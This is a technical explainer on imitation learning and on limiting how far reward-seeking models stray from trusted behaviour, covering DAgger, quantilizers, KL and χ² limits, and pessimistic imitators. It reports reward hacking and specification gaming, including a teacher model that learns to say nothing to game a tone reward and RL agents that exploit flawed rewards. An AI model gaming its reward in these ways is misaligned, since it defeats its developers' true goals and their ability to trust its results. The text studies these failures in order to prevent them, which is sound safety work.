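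The extra factor of T can return when no setting of the model can reproduce the expert and even the best one makes mistakes at a fixed rate per step. Foster and colleagues also construct a two-step task in which the expert's first move is extremely hard to predict but the second is easy to learn. A learner that only has demonstrations needs a great many, while one that can ask what to do after its own first move needs very few. Software work may often resemble this task, since predicting how an engineer would begin can be harder than learning to repair a failing test.

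### Training on the model's own outputs

Importance weights can't correct for situations that the demonstrations never include. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's method, Dataset Aggregation (DAgger), collects them instead:

1. Train the model on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the model attempt the task, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each one.
4. Add the expert's answers to the data, retrain on everything, and repeat from step 2.

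Suppose one mistake adds at most u to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The extra cost is then at most uTε, where ε is now the error rate in situations the model itself reaches. With 100 steps, an error rate of 0.1% and u = 3, this bound is 0.3. The guarantee is much weaker when mistakes are irreversible. If deleting a database ruins the rest of the task, u can be as large as T, and the bound again grows quadratically with T.

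For language models, the expert, or teacher, is often a larger model. In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer, the teacher computes next-token probabilities at each point in it, and training reduces the reverse KL from the student to the teacher. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) adapts DAgger to software repair. In each round, the student and the teacher both contribute actions to new attempts, and the student then trains on the teacher's labels.

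*Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) has the student begin a task and the expert take over partway through. This produces a continuous demonstration of how to recover from the student's position, which suits ordinary fine-tuning. But after the takeover, the situations come from the expert's actions, so DAgger's guarantee no longer applies. The developer should exclude the student's part from the loss, or training will reinforce the mistakes the expert had to correct.

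Training only on the student's own outputs leaves a different gap, because a student that never starts a good line of reasoning gets no practice at continuing one. *CoRD* (2026) measured the distance between students and their teachers in situations the teachers had reached. Before training, this distance was 1.5 to 2.4 times as large as in the students' own situations, and on-policy distillation left most of it in place. *CoRD* keeps the same loss but changes which situations the student trains on, and it improved average scores on five mathematics benchmarks for all six students tested.

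The teacher's predictions may also be poor when it continues a partial answer it would never have written itself. *Meet Students Where They Are* (2026) trains the teacher to continue from the beginnings of students' answers, rewarding it for reaching the correct result. Students then did better on average than with ordinary on-policy distillation, or with a teacher given the same kind of training on complete problems. This result suggests that the teacher's probabilities can be a bad target after a student's mistake, although distillation is usually described as matching them everywhere.

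Training a model on its own outputs isn't always worth the extra computation. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) found that carefully tuned training on several teachers' outputs passed on their abilities about as well as on-policy distillation. Its review of earlier work on agents found that training on a teacher's runs worked for single tasks but worked less well when developers combined tasks. These results fit Foster and colleagues' theory that demonstrations are enough if the student can reproduce the teacher closely.

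A developer can test whether the model's mistakes are recoverable by stopping some of its runs halfway and having both the model and the expert finish them. The model also finishes some runs that the expert began. Suppose the model succeeds in 80% of the runs the expert began but only 50% of its own. If the expert can complete 75% of the model's runs, most of the mistakes are recoverable, and training on corrections should help. If the expert completes only 52%, most of the failing runs are already unrecoverable by the halfway point, and the model needs to avoid those early mistakes.

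## Holding a reward-seeking model close to trusted behaviour

Some mistakes can't be undone, such as deleting the only copy of a database or telling a patient to take a lethal dose. A developer may want a model to earn more reward than the reference writers could, without doing anything disastrous that the reward doesn't penalise. A common approach is to let the model pursue the reward while limiting how far it departs from trusted behaviour. In this section, ρ is the distribution of trusted answers.

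Reference data used this way needs a different kind of quality. A model that matches ρ repeats its errors at the same rate, so the average error rate matters most. A reward-seeking model can learn to constantly repeat one rare error that happens to score well. Mediocre answers do little harm, because the reward steers the model away from them, but catastrophic ones have to be almost absent from the data.

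### Capping the density ratio

Suppose the trained model never makes an answer more than c times as likely as trusted behaviour does, so π(y|x) ≤ c·ρ(y|x) for every y. For any set B of bad answers, adding up the inequality over B gives

π(B|x) = Σ π(y|x) ≤ c·Σ ρ(y|x) = c·ρ(B|x)

Bad outcomes therefore become at most c times as common. If 1 in 10,000 trusted answers is harmful and c is 100, at most 1% of the model's answers are harmful. The developer doesn't need to know which answers are harmful, because the inequality holds for every set B. (RDRO's target obeys a cap of this kind relative to its starting model.)

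In the running example, where a tenth of the reference answers are wrong, a cap of 10 would let a reward-seeking model be wrong every time.

A harm rate of 1% is far too high for many uses. To keep it below one in a million with c = 100, the trusted rate must be below one in 100 million, and establishing that by random checks would take about 300 million answers, all harmless. An ordinary chat model may be a poor source of trusted answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) finds that instruction-tuned models answer many requests harmfully if sampled often enough, even without prompts designed to defeat their safety training. It also shows how to measure such rates with fewer samples, by sampling from a version of the model steered towards unsafe answers and correcting for the steering.

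The cap has to cover the whole outcome, because an agent that may make each action 1.1 times as likely can make a particular sequence of 100 actions almost 14,000 times as likely.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor built a design on this result in *Quantilizers* (2016), which her employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), summarises in *New paper* (2015). A q-quantilizer ranks the trusted answers by reward and picks at random from the top share q, in proportion to their trusted probabilities. The top answers have a total probability of q under ρ, so rescaling their probabilities to sum to 1 makes each answer at most 1/q times as likely. A quantilizer that uses the top 1% therefore caps the increase at a factor of 100.

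Among models with a given cap, the quantilizer earns the most reward, because it gives the best answers as much probability as the cap allows. Sampling n answers and keeping the best one also satisfies a cap, with c = n, since an answer can't be chosen unless it is among the n samples.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) assumes that the harm the reward leaves out averages at most k under trusted behaviour. The quantilizer's true value is then at least its average reward minus k/q.

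For example, suppose trusted answers earn an average reward of 0.6 and the top 1% earn 0.9. If k is 0.001, the quantilizer's true value is at least 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, while copying trusted behaviour guarantees only 0.599. If k is 0.01, the quantilizer's guarantee falls to −0.1, so copying is the safer choice.

The guarantee also assumes that any effects the reward leaves out are harmful. Suppose trusted doctors occasionally add a warning that saves a life, and the reward ignores it. A quantilizer may discard those answers because they rank below the top 1%. Carey proves that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only exact imitation has any guarantee. *When to use quantilization* therefore lists as one condition for using a quantilizer that it must not make very large unseen benefits rarer.

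A more basic objection is that the protection disappears when the task requires exceptional ability. If only one trusted answer in a billion would solve a problem, a quantilizer needs a q of about one in a billion to solve it reliably. It can then make any answer up to a billion times more likely than it was under the trusted behaviour, a cap so loose that it rules out almost nothing.

Repeated decisions are also a problem, as MIRI acknowledges. If a disaster requires four actions in a row, and trusted people take each one independently a tenth of the time, they cause the disaster once in 10,000 attempts. A quantilizer that picks from the top 10% of actions at each step can take all four every time. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions and gives an efficient algorithm, but it relies on an assumption about the independence of costs at different steps.

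Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. In one, a one-legged robot that should have hopped forward was rewarded for leaning forward. Ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the flaw in all three, and the quantilizers did better on the true goal. But they clearly beat imitation of the demonstrations only on the hopping task, and only when they used the top 1%. On the other two, they did somewhat worse than imitation. One of these was a pinball game, the only task where the theory offered a guarantee. A shortage of data may explain part of the pinball result, because there were only 380 recorded games, and the top 1% of those is about four.

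### Choosing the cap from data

A developer usually knows what harm rate is tolerable but not which cap would achieve it. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, calculate the cap from a safe model's record:

1. Collect answers from the safe model and note which were harmful.
2. For a candidate cap, cut each answer's probability under the reward-trained model to at most that multiple of its probability under the safe model, then rescale.
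3. Estimate the new harm rate by weighting the recorded answers by their density ratios, with a margin that counts one extra answer as harmful.
4. Start with a small cap and raise it until the estimate would exceed the tolerance.

Step 2 can leave harmful answers more likely than the cap allows. Suppose they have a probability of 0.0001 under the safe model and 0.5 under the reward-trained one. Capping the probability at 100 times the safe model's cuts the 0.5 to 0.01, but if the other answers are unaffected, rescaling raises it to about 0.02. The estimate in step 3 accounts for this because it uses the rescaled probabilities.

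The average harm rate is then at most the tolerance plus a term that depends on how much replacing one recorded answer could change the cap. The guarantee covers the average over prompts, not each prompt, and assumes the mix of prompts stays the same.

Prinster and colleagues tested the method with a 14-million-parameter model that proposed sequences for a simulated molecule-design task. Without a cap, over 80% of its proposals soon broke the task's constraints. The method kept violations near the chosen level. Tolerances above 60% gave slightly better designs than no cap, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts.

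The tolerance for catastrophes must be much lower. If it is 1 in 10,000 and some answers become 100 times as likely, the margin in step 3 alone exceeds the tolerance unless the developer has recorded about a million answers.

### What a KL budget allows

Most developers limit KL divergence from the starting model instead of capping the ratio between the two models' probabilities for each answer. A KL limit is a much weaker safeguard. If an outcome has probability p under the starting model, the trained model can make it certain by multiplying the probability of every answer that leads to it by 1/p, which gives a KL divergence of log(1/p) nats. When p is 1 in 10,000, that is 9.2 nats in total, or 0.03 nats per token for a 300-token answer.

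Smaller increases in the harm rate require far less divergence from trusted behaviour. The table starts from a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 and includes chi-squared (χ²) divergence, which is the average of π/π0 − 1 over the model's own answers.

| Harm rate after training | Ratio needed | KL (nats) | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 0.036 | 0.98 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 0.60 | 100 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 3.9 | 2,499 |
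| 100% | 10,000 | 9.2 | 9,999 |

Making the starting model safer helps less under a KL budget than under a cap on the probability ratio or a χ² limit. If the model's harm rate falls from one in 10,000 to one in a million, a fixed ratio cap allows 100 times less harm and a χ² limit of 1 allows about 10 times less. But the KL budget needed to make the harm certain rises only from 9.2 to 13.8 nats. Total variation is worse still, since a limit of 0.01 lets a model take an action 1% of the time even if trusted people never take it.

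A budget that leaves room for harm leads to it only if the reward favours it. In the tilted target described earlier, an answer's odds rise by a factor of exp(r/β). If a harmful answer's reward is mistakenly 1 higher than the others' and β is 0.1, its probability rises from 1 in 10,000 to 69%.

A large enough β can remedy this. By the same formula, if every reward lies between 0 and 1, the target makes no answer more than exp(1/β) times as likely as the reference model does, so a β of 0.22 caps this factor at just under 100. The cap holds exactly only if training reaches its target, and a β this large also limits how much the model can improve.

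A harm rate of 1% barely raises the average KL, so a developer should also calculate π/π0 for whole sampled answers and read the answers with the highest ratios.

### Rewards with extreme errors

KL limits fail completely if the reward occasionally contains enormous errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies rewards that equal an answer's true value plus an error. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows.

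Suppose the chance of a reward error above t is 1/t³ under the starting model. Errors above 1,000 then have a probability of one in a billion. Raising that probability to 1% increases the average reward by at least about 10, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the starting model. Raising the probability of errors above 100,000 from 10⁻¹⁵ to 1 in 10,000 also adds at least about 10, but with a KL divergence of only 0.0024 nats. A model can therefore gain unlimited reward at a KL divergence approaching zero by favouring ever larger and rarer errors, with no improvement in true value.

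If errors in the reward are light-tailed, a limited KL divergence allows only a limited gain in reward. If the errors are also unrelated to true value, weakening the KL penalty lets true value grow without limit. Kwa and colleagues think real errors probably depend on true value, so even light tails don't make a KL penalty safe.

They then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found no clear evidence of them. In one test, they searched for text that the 7-billion-parameter Starling reward model would overrate. A model that gave the best text from this search in 1% of its responses would diverge from the reference model by 13.35 nats, and its average reward would rise by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of all possible texts, so it can't rule out rarer and larger errors.

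A developer can remove the problem by limiting the reward to a fixed range. Kwa and colleagues caution that this can create new errors when the real stakes are extreme. For example, a clipped reward may penalize a trading model no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one.

Another option is to change the penalty to a Rényi divergence. Rényi divergences range from KL to the logarithm of the largest density ratio, so limiting one falls between a KL budget and a cap on that ratio. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that a Rényi limit prevents unlimited reward inflation for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards.

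### Penalising large ratios and unfamiliar situations

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue for χ² divergence. They assume only that the reward and the true goal have a correlation of r under the starting model. With improvements measured in standard deviations, they prove that

true improvement ≥ (1/r)·(reward improvement − √((1 − r²)·χ²))

If r is 0.8, a reward improvement of 1 with a χ² of 1 guarantees a true improvement of at least 0.5. With a χ² of 4, the lower bound is −0.25, so the model may have become worse.

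For agents, the theorem requires measuring χ² over the situations a model reaches as well as its actions. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, giving slightly less insulin each time barely changed the individual actions but led to dangerous glucose levels. For chat, the two ways of measuring divergence are equivalent. The table shows the median true score with the best setting of each penalty. The "true" score for chat came from a larger reward model.

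| Limit on the model | Diabetes (thousands) | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| No limit | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL, actions only | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| χ², actions only | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| KL, situations and actions | −48.9 | equivalent |
| χ², situations and actions | −47.6 | equivalent |

Including situations made a large difference in the diabetes task, but switching from KL to χ² made little difference in either task. The theorem therefore supports χ² more than these scores do.

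A developer can also correct the reward itself. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tunes the reward model to avoid overestimating unfamiliar answers. Models trained with this reward model performed well without a KL penalty, even though they moved far from the starting model. However, good average performance doesn't rule out rare disasters.

### When the trusted behaviour is only a prediction

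Developers can't calculate ρ(y|x) for real people, so they usually train a model, π0, to imitate the trusted answers and then hold the reward-seeking model close to π0. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that this constraint can still allow the reward-seeking model to do things the trusted people never would.

Training the imitator π0 to match trusted people ρ makes KL(ρ‖π0) small, and the penalty keeps KL(π‖π0) small for the reward-seeking model π, but safety depends on KL(π‖ρ). Suppose trusted people never take a certain action and the imitator gives it a probability of 1%. The trusted people's divergence from the imitator, KL(ρ‖π0), is then only 0.01 nats. If the reward-seeking model takes the action every time, its divergence from the imitator is 4.6 nats, but its divergence from the trusted people is infinite. Capping the model's probability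 for each action at 100 times the imitator's would allow the same behaviour.

More demonstrations should reduce that 1% in familiar situations. Cohen and colleagues prove that unfamiliar ones are different, even for an ideal Bayesian imitator. This imitator considers every computer program that might describe the demonstrators, and gives shorter programs more weight. The argument has four steps:

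1. Take any program that fits the demonstrations. A slightly longer one behaves identically until some event that has never happened, then pursues the reward.
2. The demonstrations can't distinguish the two programs, because the event hasn't occurred.
3. If the addition takes 20 bits to describe, the longer program has about a millionth of the shorter one's weight.
4. When the event occurs, the imitator therefore gives the reward-seeking behaviour a probability of about one in a million. A model can adopt that behaviour permanently for about 14 nats in total.

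More data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened. As the data grows, the complexity of the simplest such event increases more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit.

To look for this effect in a real model, the researchers used Mixtral-8x7B, a base model trained only to predict text, as the imitator. Mixtral was also part of the environment, where it played a student while a second model learned to play the teacher. The teacher's reward was higher when the student's replies had a more positive tone. Each 256-token conversation had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats.

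The teacher learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counts as neutral and reliably earns 0.5. With a 20-nat budget, the teacher also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. It used much of its budget at the start, and staying silent after that used little more of it. In longer conversations with the same budget, empty replies were at least as frequent. GPT-3.5-turbo preferred the untrained teacher to the 10-nat one 85% of the time and to the 20-nat one 89% of the time.

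With a KL budget of 10 nats, a model can always do something that the imitator does in only one of 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers fall silent even that often, which would mean the imitator overestimated the behaviour, but they didn't measure how often real teachers do it. The experiment supports the claim that a model can switch to a simple behaviour and stay there with little KL divergence from the imitator. It doesn't test whether the most rewarding and dangerous strategies are simple, and no current imitator resembles the ideal one in the proof.

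### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues solve this by using an imitator that never gives an action more probability than the trusted people do. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) had already designed one in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. It keeps every description of the demonstrator that is still plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator what to do.

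| | Action A | Action B | Action C | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | – |
| Description 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | – |
| Description 3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | – |
| Ordinary average | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.07 | – |
| Pessimistic imitator | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

If the first description is true, the demonstrator never takes action C. A reward-seeking model held close to the ordinary average could take C every time with a divergence of 2.7 nats from that average, but one held close to the pessimistic imitator could never take it.

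As long as the true description is on the list, the imitator never gives anything a higher probability than the trusted people's distribution ρ does. A KL limit measured against the imitator is therefore at least as strict as the same limit measured against the trusted people, and the same holds for a cap on the probability ratio. Neither limit rules out harm that the trusted people occasionally cause.

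The parameter α sets how unlikely a description must be before the imitator drops it. The chance of ever dropping the true description is at most α divided by its initial weight. A smaller α is safer, but the imitator then keeps more descriptions and requests help more often.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda tried this on a simulated travel agency, where an assistant learned to choose restaurants for three demanding clients. It considered about 531,000 descriptions of the agent it was imitating, with α set to 10⁻¹⁴. Over 20 runs, it asked for help an average of 487 times, or about 4% of the roughly 12,300 times a client needed a restaurant, and no client left. The proven limit on the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking is around 10⁵⁰ for this example, which is too large to predict how much help a real system would need.

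The design has other drawbacks. Someone must be available to answer, and a model that stays this close to human behaviour may achieve less than it could. The list must contain the true description of the demonstrator, which is unrealistic when the demonstrator is human. Nobody knows how to run the method at the scale of a language model. One possible approximation is to train several imitators and take their lowest probabilities, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend it where catastrophes are possible. If all the imitators make the same wrong prediction about what people would do, their agreement offers no protection.

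Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that when mistakes are irreversible, any learner in a fully general setting must either keep asking its mentor for help or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. If the mentor's behaviour belongs to a class that is learnable in the standard sense, the rate of asking can fall towards zero while the learner becomes nearly as safe as the mentor. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), the learner acts alone if its situation is close to one it has already asked about, and otherwise asks for help. For a language model, the difficult part is deciding which situations count as close, since two requests can differ by one word and need opposite answers.
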